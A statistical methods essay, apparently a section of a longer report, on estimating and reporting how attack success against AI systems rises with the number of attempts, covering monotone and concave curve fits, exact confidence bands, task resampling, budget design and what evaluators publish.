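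An evaluator who knows the false-positive rate can correct for it. Suppose the judge recognises every real success and wrongly passes a share f of failures, the same on every task. The judge then records a failure with probability (1 − p)(1 − f) at each attempt, and averaging over tasks gives

recorded failure rate at k = (1 − f)^k × true failure rate at k

If the recorded success rate at 50 attempts is 60% and f is 1%, the true failure rate is 0.40/0.605, or 66%, and the true success rate is 34%. With f at 0.5%, the true success rate would be 49%. With f at 2%, false successes alone would produce a recorded rate of 64%, more than the 60% observed. Correcting the rate at 50 attempts therefore requires a very precise estimate of f, and so a large sample of hand-checked failures. Checking the recorded successes directly is usually easier.

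### Curves that rise but do not flatten steadily

An attacker who learns from failures can break concavity but not monotonicity, because earlier successes still count. Suppose the chance of success is 5% on each of the first three attempts and 40% on every attempt after that, once the attacker has learned something useful. With unlimited runs, isotonic regression would reproduce the true rates. Concave regression, started from zero success at zero attempts, would not:

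| Attempts | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 5% | 10% | 49% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Concave fit | 11% | 23% | 45% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

The concave fit more than doubles the estimated success rates at one and two attempts, because it has to spread the later jump over the earlier budgets. It barely changes the estimates from eight attempts on. The error therefore matters most to an evaluator who wants to know how much an attacker can do with very few attempts.

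A minimum useful number of tokens per run has the same effect. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short ones, which gives a rough idea of that minimum. The ten short runs did better once the total reached about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench, 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath, and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Dividing by ten suggests that a separate run becomes worthwhile at about 2,000 tokens for a medical question but about a million for a FrontierMath problem.

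If the curve for a FrontierMath run is nearly flat up to that point, concave regression would wrongly show steady progress there. Isotonic regression can fit the flat start, so it is the safer choice when the budget is in tokens.

### What the fit does to a real fall

Suppose the true success rate is 0.6 at one budget and 0.3 at the next, with equal numbers of runs at each. Isotonic regression pools the two, and with enough runs the fit is 0.45 at both, so the fitted curve doesn't show the drop. The estimate is 15 percentage points too low at the smaller budget and 15 points too high at the larger one. Extra runs make the fitted values more precise but don't reduce these errors.

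Chatterjee and colleagues prove in general that if the true rates are not nondecreasing, the isotonic fit estimates the nondecreasing sequence closest to them in squared distance. Applying the pooling algorithm to the true rates gives this sequence. If the true rates only fall, it is a flat line at their average. Bellec shows that least squares under a false assumption of convexity likewise estimates the closest convex sequence, and turning the curve upside down extends the argument to concavity.

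A curve that rises and then falls is harder to spot because the monotone fit looks ordinary. If the true rates at the six budgets are 10%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 50% and 30%, the nearest monotone curve is 10%, 20%, 40%, 47%, 47% and 47%. A reader would conclude that success levels off at about 47% from 8 attempts onward, when it actually peaks at 60% and then falls to 30%.

With only a few runs, however, the false assumption adds little to the average error. If the true rate falls from 0.6 to 0.3 between two budgets and each budget gets five runs, the expected total squared error is 0.090 for the raw rates and 0.101 for the isotonic fit. The two errors are close because averaging the rates removes about as much noise as it adds bias. With 50 runs per budget, the errors are 0.009 for the raw rates and 0.050 for the fit, more than five times as large. More runs also reduce the benefit of the constraint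 when it is true.

An analyst who expects a peak can use concave regression and let the curve turn downwards. This would reproduce the rates in the last example exactly, since the gain per attempt there never increases. A more general option is to allow any curve that rises up to some budget and then falls, trying each possible peak and keeping the one with the smallest squared error. Bellec proves that, for large numbers of budgets, least squares with one change of direction has error rates similar to those of isotonic regression.

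On the six-budget example, this rise-then-fall method gives the same fit as isotonic regression, because the best-fitting peak is at budget 32. But if the raw rate at the largest budget is low by chance, the fitted curve will fall there even though the true rate may not.

### Could five runs reveal a fall?

Suppose an attack succeeds in four of five runs at one budget and in one of five at the next larger budget. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a drop at least this large if the two true success rates are equal, given the total number of successes. There are 252 ways to place five successes among ten runs, and 26 of them put at least four at the smaller budget. The one-sided p-value is therefore 26/252, or about 10%, so the observed drop from 80% to 20% is not statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold.

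Only three results would pass: five successes followed by none, five followed by one, and four followed by none. If the true success rates are 60% and 30%, the chance of getting one of these results is about 8%. Even if the true rate falls from 90% to 10%, the chance is 74%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 60% to 30%, the evaluator would need about 40 runs at each budget.

Part of the problem is that Fisher's test is very conservative with so few runs. When the true rates are equal, its false alarm rate is at most about 1%, well below the permitted 5%. With Barnard's test, another exact test, five successes followed by two and three followed by none also count as significant falls. That doubles the chance of detecting the fall from 0.6 to 0.3, to about 17%. Four successes followed by one still falls just short of significance, with a p-value of 5.5%.

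For more than two budgets, an order-restricted likelihood-ratio test can check all the reversals at once. Its statistic, T, is twice the logarithm of the ratio between the likelihood under the raw rates and the likelihood under the isotonic fit. Hu and colleagues used the same statistic to look for faulty test questions. T is zero if the raw rates already rise. The p-value depends on how large T becomes by chance when the true curve never falls. Chance reversals are most common if all the true rates are equal, so analysts use that case as the reference. In large samples, T then follows a mixture of chi-squared distributions, with weights that depend on how often pooling leaves one distinct value, two, three and so on. For two budgets, T is zero half the time and otherwise chi-squared with one degree of freedom, which puts the 5% cutoff at 2.71.

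In the six-budget example, T is 1.98 and the mixture gives a p-value of about 0.65, so the two reversals are compatible with a rising curve.

The large-sample formula is unreliable with five runs, though. Four successes in five runs at one budget and one in five at the next give T = 3.85 and an apparent p-value of 2.5%, less than half the 5.5% from Barnard's test. With five runs at each of two budgets, the 2.71 cutoff produces false alarms up to 9% of the time. It is safer to simulate many data sets with the actual numbers of runs, as Hu and colleagues did.

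A second likelihood-ratio test, often reported alongside this one, compares the isotonic fit with a flat line to see whether success rises at all. For the six-budget example, the statistic is 11.1 and the p-value is roughly 0.004. The same 30 runs give strong evidence that success is higher at some larger budget than at some smaller one, but almost no information about whether it falls somewhere in between, so the small p-value doesn't support the monotone assumption.

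Using more tasks makes a fall in average success much easier to detect. With five runs per budget on each of the same 100 tasks, an evaluator has 500 runs at each budget and an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about eight percentage points in the average. The evaluator will still miss most falls on individual tasks, and the average can rise while success falls on many tasks, as happened in Bahuguna's voting experiment.

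Logs are far more informative than a comparison of separate runs for checking whether models abandon correct answers. A single run that reaches a correct answer but ends with a wrong one proves that this can happen, and counting such losses against the gains shows whether the last-answer curve is rising or falling. The forced-answer method of Caldarella and colleagues gives the same information for models that answer only once.

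A test on five runs will usually miss a real fall, so a nonsignificant result does not justify showing only the fitted curve. Evaluators should plot the raw rates as points beside the fit and give the number of successes and runs at each budget. Nguyen and colleagues also advise keeping every response in order, and the result for each request, so other researchers can check the reported figures and repeat the evaluation.

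## How should uncertainty be reported and runs be spent?

The usual ways to put error bars on a curve are unreliable for isotonic fits. The best known is the bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement and refits the curve thousands of times to see how much the fit varies. In the six-budget example, all five runs at budget 1 failed, so every resample also has five failures there and the fitted rate is always zero. The bootstrap interval is therefore 0% to 0%, which is as misleading as a standard error of zero.

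The textbook standard error has a different fault: it assumes that the analyst decided which budgets to pool before seeing the data. Isotonic regression pools budgets 8 and 16, which together had three successes in ten runs, so the textbook formula gives an error of √(0.3 × 0.7/10), or 14 percentage points. But the algorithm pooled these budgets because the observed success rate was lower at 16 than at 8.

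### Why more data does not rescue the bootstrap

The zero-width interval comes from having few runs, but the bootstrap also fails in large samples. Guntuboyina and Sen review the theory for n evenly spaced budgets with one noisy rate at each. Where the true curve has a positive slope, the error at a single budget behaves like

n^(1/3) × (fitted rate − true rate) ≈ (4σ² × slope)^(1/3) × C

where σ² is the noise variance and C follows a fixed, non-normal distribution named after Herman Chernoff. To turn this into an interval, the analyst needs the slope of the true curve. The isotonic fit cannot supply it, because a staircase has a slope of zero on each step and no slope at the jumps.

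The ordinary bootstrap fails for a related reason. It draws new data from a staircase, and a fit to such data varies differently from a fit to data from a smooth curve. One remedy is to smooth the staircase before drawing from it. This gives valid intervals in large samples, but the analyst must then choose the amount of smoothing, which isotonic regression does not require. For concave regression, Guntuboyina and Sen expect the same failure and the same remedy but know of no proof.

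If the set of budgets is fixed and the true success rates all differ, the problem fades as runs accumulate. With enough runs, the raw rates fall in the right order, so monotone regression pools nothing and ordinary binomial errors apply, but five runs are far too few for this.

### Likelihood-ratio intervals

A likelihood-ratio interval avoids estimating the slope. The analyst picks a candidate value for the success rate at one budget, refits the curve with that value fixed, and checks how much less probable the observed counts become. The interval contains every candidate that lowers this probability only slightly.

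In the example, the isotonic fit at budget 8 is 30%. If the true rate there were 50%, the rate at budget 16 would also have to be at least 50%, and the observed counts would be about 2.3 times less probable than under the unrestricted isotonic fit. If the rate at budget 8 were 70%, they would be about 30 times less probable. So 50% is quite compatible with the data, but 70% is hard to defend.

The standard cutoff for "small" comes from the same many-budget theory, in which the limiting distribution of the likelihood ratio does not depend on the slope. With six budgets and five runs, I would not trust that cutoff and would instead find one by simulation or use limits that are exact for small samples.

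### Exact limits on the six-budget example

Clopper–Pearson limits are exact for any number of runs. The upper limit is the highest success rate at which the chance of seeing no more successes than we observed is at least δ. The lower limit is the lowest rate at which the chance of seeing at least as many is at least δ. To cover all six budgets jointly with 95% confidence, we divide the allowed 5% chance of error equally among the twelve limits, two per budget, which gives δ = 0.05/12, or about 0.4%.

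If the true curve never falls, a lower limit at one budget also holds at every larger budget, and an upper limit also holds at every smaller one. At each budget, we can therefore use the highest lower limit from that budget or any smaller one, and the lowest upper limit from that budget or any larger one. This does not reduce confidence, because if all twelve original limits are right, so are the new ones.

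| Budget (attempts) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Separate limits | 0–67% | 0.1–82% | 0–67% | 2–92% | 0.1–82% | 18–99.9% |
| After carrying | 0–67% | 0.1–67% | 0.1–67% | 2–82% | 2–82% | 18–99.9% |
| With pooled blocks | 0–46% | 0.02–56% | 0.02–62% | 1–79% | 2–87% | 13–99.98% |

Carrying the limits across budgets narrows the band's average width from 78 to 74 percentage points. Nearly all of the narrowing is at budgets 2 and 8, where the next larger budget has a lower upper limit. The band does not change at budgets 1 and 32.

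The last row uses a method from *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022), which checks whether events happen as often as forecast. The method also computes limits for every block of neighbouring budgets. In the example, budgets 1, 2 and 4 together had one success in 15 runs. On a rising curve, the rate at budget 1 is no higher than at the other two, so the upper limit of 46% computed from all 15 runs is valid for budget 1. Six budgets form 21 blocks, so δ must shrink to 0.05/42. The average width falls to 69 points, but the band gets wider at budgets 16 and 32, where pooling narrows it less than the stricter δ widens it.

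Assuming that the true curve is also concave and starts at zero narrows the carried band by only another two points on average across the six budgets. Under this assumption, success at 16 attempts must be at least half of success at 32, so the lower limit at 16 rises from 2% to 9%.

All these bands are too wide to support more than a few firm conclusions. An evaluator needs roughly 150 runs per budget to get limits about ten percentage points either side of a true rate of 30%, with the same joint confidence. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend at least 5,000 observations for their own application.

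An analyst should not carry ordinary 95% intervals across budgets in this way. Each interval has up to a 5% chance of missing the true value, so the chance that at least one of six misses can reach 26%. Carrying then spreads the bad limit to other budgets. If only one budget matters, an analyst can use Morris's method, as Oron and Flournoy do. It starts from a Clopper–Pearson limit at one end of the range and uses the order to tighten the later limits. Its coverage at each budget is at least the stated level.

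### The Yang–Barber band

Yang and Barber derive a band from their result that isotonic regression never magnifies errors. In the form that Dimitriadis and colleagues give for successes and failures, the analyst averages the fitted rates over a block with r runs in total and adds or subtracts

√( log((m² + m)/α) / (2r) )

where m is the number of budgets and 1 − α the confidence level. The upper limit at a budget is the lowest value from any block that starts there or later, and the lower limit is the highest value from any block that ends there or earlier.

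On the six-budget example, the band's upper limits are 53%, 61%, 71%, 88%, 100% and 100%, and every lower limit is zero. At budget 32, where four of five runs succeeded, the band therefore runs from 0% to 100%. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that this band is never narrower than their exact band, because its margin does not account for the lower variance of rates near 0 or 1.

The band's advantage appears when the true curve falls somewhere, because the band still covers the monotone curve closest to the truth. If the analyst knows that the true rate never drops by more than ε between a smaller budget and any larger one, widening the band by ε on each side covers the true curve too.

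The exact band offers no such protection, but it can show that success falls as the budget grows. If a lower limit is above an upper limit at the same budget, no rising curve fits between them, and the analyst can reject monotonicity at the chosen level. This takes extreme data. With the separate limits, five successes at one budget and none at the next are not enough. With pooled blocks, ten straight successes over two budgets followed by ten straight failures over the next two are just enough, since the lower limit is then 51% and the upper limit 49%.

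### Tasks are a sample too

The exact limits assume that every run uses a fresh task. Most evaluators instead run the same tasks several times, and their results vary for two reasons. If T tasks each get r runs at some budget, and p is a task's success rate at that budget, the variance of the average is

Var(p)/T + E[p(1 − p)]/(T·r)

The first term comes from the choice of tasks and the second from chance variation between runs of the same task. Suppose half the tasks have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1. With 30 tasks and five runs each, the standard error is 7.7 points, but an analyst who resampled only the runs would report 2.4. Doubling the runs per task lowers the standard error only to 7.5 points, while doubling the number of tasks lowers it to 5.4. The 150 runs give about the same precision as 42 runs each on a different task, so binomial limits based on 150 would be much too narrow.

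The remedy is to resample tasks. The analyst draws 30 tasks with replacement, keeps all the results for each drawn task together at every budget, and averages again. These draws can also set joint limits on the raw averages, which are then carried as before, to avoid bootstrapping the isotonic fit. Resampling needs a reasonable number of tasks with mixed results. If no run succeeded at some budget, every resample gives zero there too. Variation between tasks also explains the wide intervals that Tironi and colleagues got from 30 tasks. An evaluator who cares only about those 30 tasks can leave out the first term, but should say so.

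Keeping each task's results together also deals with the correlation along a nested curve. Kazdan and colleagues show that for one task with both successes and failures, the direct estimate at one budget determines the estimates at all the others, at least until the estimates reach 100%. One success in five attempts gives 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% at budgets of one to five attempts, so all five points come from a single count. The points also differ in precision. For a task with p = 0.1, the standard error is 13 percentage points at one attempt and 49 at five. An ordinary regression through these points will therefore give far too small an error.

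### Many budgets or many runs?

An evaluator with 30 runs could test six budgets five times each or three budgets ten times each. *Estimating Distributions with Failure Rate Properties from Noisy Quantile Data* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of this choice. In one of its examples, a firm inspects each of its machines once, at a set age, and learns only whether the machine has failed by then. A machine's failure corresponds to an attack's first success, and its age to the sampling budget. The paper uses "knots" to mean the inspection ages, not the joints in a spline.

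Their bound on the largest error anywhere on the curve is, for k evenly spaced knots and N observations in total, of the order

k/√N + 1/k

The first term grows with k because each knot gets fewer observations, and the second shrinks because the gaps between knots get smaller. Balancing the two terms makes k proportional to N^(1/4), so an evaluator with 16 times as many runs should double the number of budgets and put eight times as many runs at each. Chan and colleagues present this as a heuristic because it minimises an upper bound on the error rather than the error itself.

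In their simulations, the error fell sharply over the first few knots, then levelled off at about three knots for a gently rising curve and six for a steep one. Adding more knots did little harm because the assumed shape let data at each knot inform the estimates at its neighbours. The simulations therefore give a weaker reason than the bound does to avoid using many budgets.

Chan and colleagues also assume the wrong shape for attacks. Their machines wear out, so the chance of failing next rises with age, whereas the chance of breaking the next task falls as the easy ones are broken. The method can handle a falling chance by reversing one constraint, but they did not repeat the design simulations for that case. Even spacing also suits attack curves poorly, since much of the change can come within the first few attempts.

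Their count of observations also leaves out how many attempts each run uses. A run at budget 32 can use 32 times as many attempts as a run at budget 1, so dropping budgets 1, 2 and 4 from the six-budget design would save only 35 of its 315 attempts. The following table compares three designs with similar maximum numbers of attempts. The smooth curve is for an attack that works 5% of the time on each attempt, and the jump is from 0% success at four attempts to 80% at eight. The errors are expected squared errors summed over budgets 2 to 32, without monotone fitting.

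| Design | Attempts at most | Smooth curve | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six budgets, five runs each | 315 | 0.173 | 0.096 |
| Budgets 2, 8 and 32, seven runs each, straight lines between (log axis) | 294 | 0.093 | 0.223 |
| Nine runs capped at 32, first success logged | 288 | 0.096 | 0.053 |

Testing fewer budgets nearly halves the error on the smooth curve but more than doubles it on the jump, because straight-line interpolation puts success at four attempts at 40%. The logged design does well on both because each run records whether it had succeeded by each budget up to 32. Nine runs therefore give nine observations at every budget, and no interpolation is needed.

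Chan and colleagues wrote for people who cannot observe when a failure occurs. Evaluators can usually see which attempt first succeeds, and when they can, recording its number is the easiest improvement available. The Kaplan–Meier estimate can combine existing runs with different caps, as long as the cap does not change how a run begins.

### Sending attempts to the hardest tasks

Evaluators can also choose which tasks get more attempts. Kazdan and colleagues give the next attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by fewest attempts and then at random. Every task therefore gets one attempt first. After that, a task with a success gets no more attempts until every other task also has a success.

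Their justification starts from the estimate (1 − s/b)^k for a task's failure rate at k attempts, given s successes in b attempts. In large samples its variance is about

k² · p(1 − p)^(2k−1) / b

To minimise the total variance, the number of attempts b spent on each task should be proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)), where p is the task's success rate per attempt and k is the number of attempts in the forecast. This quantity is largest at p = 1/(2k). For a forecast at 100 attempts, a task with p = 0.005 should get about 32 times as many attempts as one with p = 0.05, because the attack will almost certainly succeed on the second task within 100 attempts.

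Impossible tasks get no attempts under the formula, since their failure rate is known to be 100%, but the most attempts under the rule. However, the formula requires p, which the evaluator doesn't know, and only repeated failure can separate an impossible task from a hard one. The formula is also a large-sample approximation, and it is poor when p is 0.005 because most sets of 100 attempts then contain at most one success.

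In simulations with 64 tasks spread evenly over all difficulties and 256 attempts in total, the rule cut the mean squared error of a beta-binomial forecast at 1,000 attempts by about two thirds. But the typical error was already below half a point, because the simulated tasks followed a beta distribution. The rule helped most when a few tasks were much harder than the rest, and barely helped when most tasks were hard. Kazdan and colleagues say that on real data they could not easily separate the rule's benefit from the benefit of the better fitting method.

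Adaptive allocation makes raw success rates misleading. If an evaluator attacks a task with p = 0.1 until an attempt succeeds, the observed success rate averages 26%. A beta-binomial fit by maximum likelihood accounts for this because the stopping rule depends only on past results, but the fit assumes that attempts are independent and that success probabilities follow a beta distribution across tasks. Singh and Singh add that when tasks get unequal numbers of attempts, their success counts no longer follow a single distribution, so the identified intervals for a fixed number of attempts do not apply directly. They advise testing the allocation and the forecast together under other assumptions about the tasks.

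A fixed cap on attempts gives most of the saving without these complications when the evaluator only needs to measure success within the tested range. The evaluator attacks each task until an attempt succeeds or the cap of, say, 32 attempts is reached, then calculates the share of tasks broken by each attempt. Stopping after a success loses no information needed for this calculation. If the success probability per attempt is 0.9 for half the tasks and 0.1 for the other half, this takes an average of 5.4 attempts per task instead of 32.

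### What to publish

Singh and Singh propose that evaluators separate three kinds of result: direct estimates, identified intervals, and forecasts that depend on a model. For the six-budget example, a complete report fits in a small table:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Design | Separate budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 attempts; five runs at each; a fresh task for every run |
| Successes | 0, 1, 0, 2, 1 and 4 |
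| Shape assumed | Success never falls as the budget grows |
| Fit | Isotonic: 0%, 10%, 10%, 30%, 30% and 80% |
| Band | Joint 95%, exact limits carried: 0–67%, 0.1–67%, 0.1–67%, 2–82%, 2–82% and 18–99.9% |
| Beyond the data | Success at 64 attempts between 28% and almost 100% (95% for this figure alone), if attempts are independent |

The design entry should also include whether budgets share attempts, the number of distinct tasks, and what made a run stop. Without this information, a reader cannot tell whether a smooth curve reflects the data or the estimator. The counts let others fit the data with a different shape constraint or none. For a spline, the fit entry should list the knots and penalty, and whether the analyst chose them after seeing the results.

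Reports should label each uncertainty band to show whether it covers all budgets jointly or each one separately, and whether it accounts for the choice of tasks. On a chart, the fitted line should stop at the largest tested budget. Any forecast beyond that budget should have a different line style, with the assumed success distribution named beside it. If the data are nested, the chart should also show the identified interval around the forecast.
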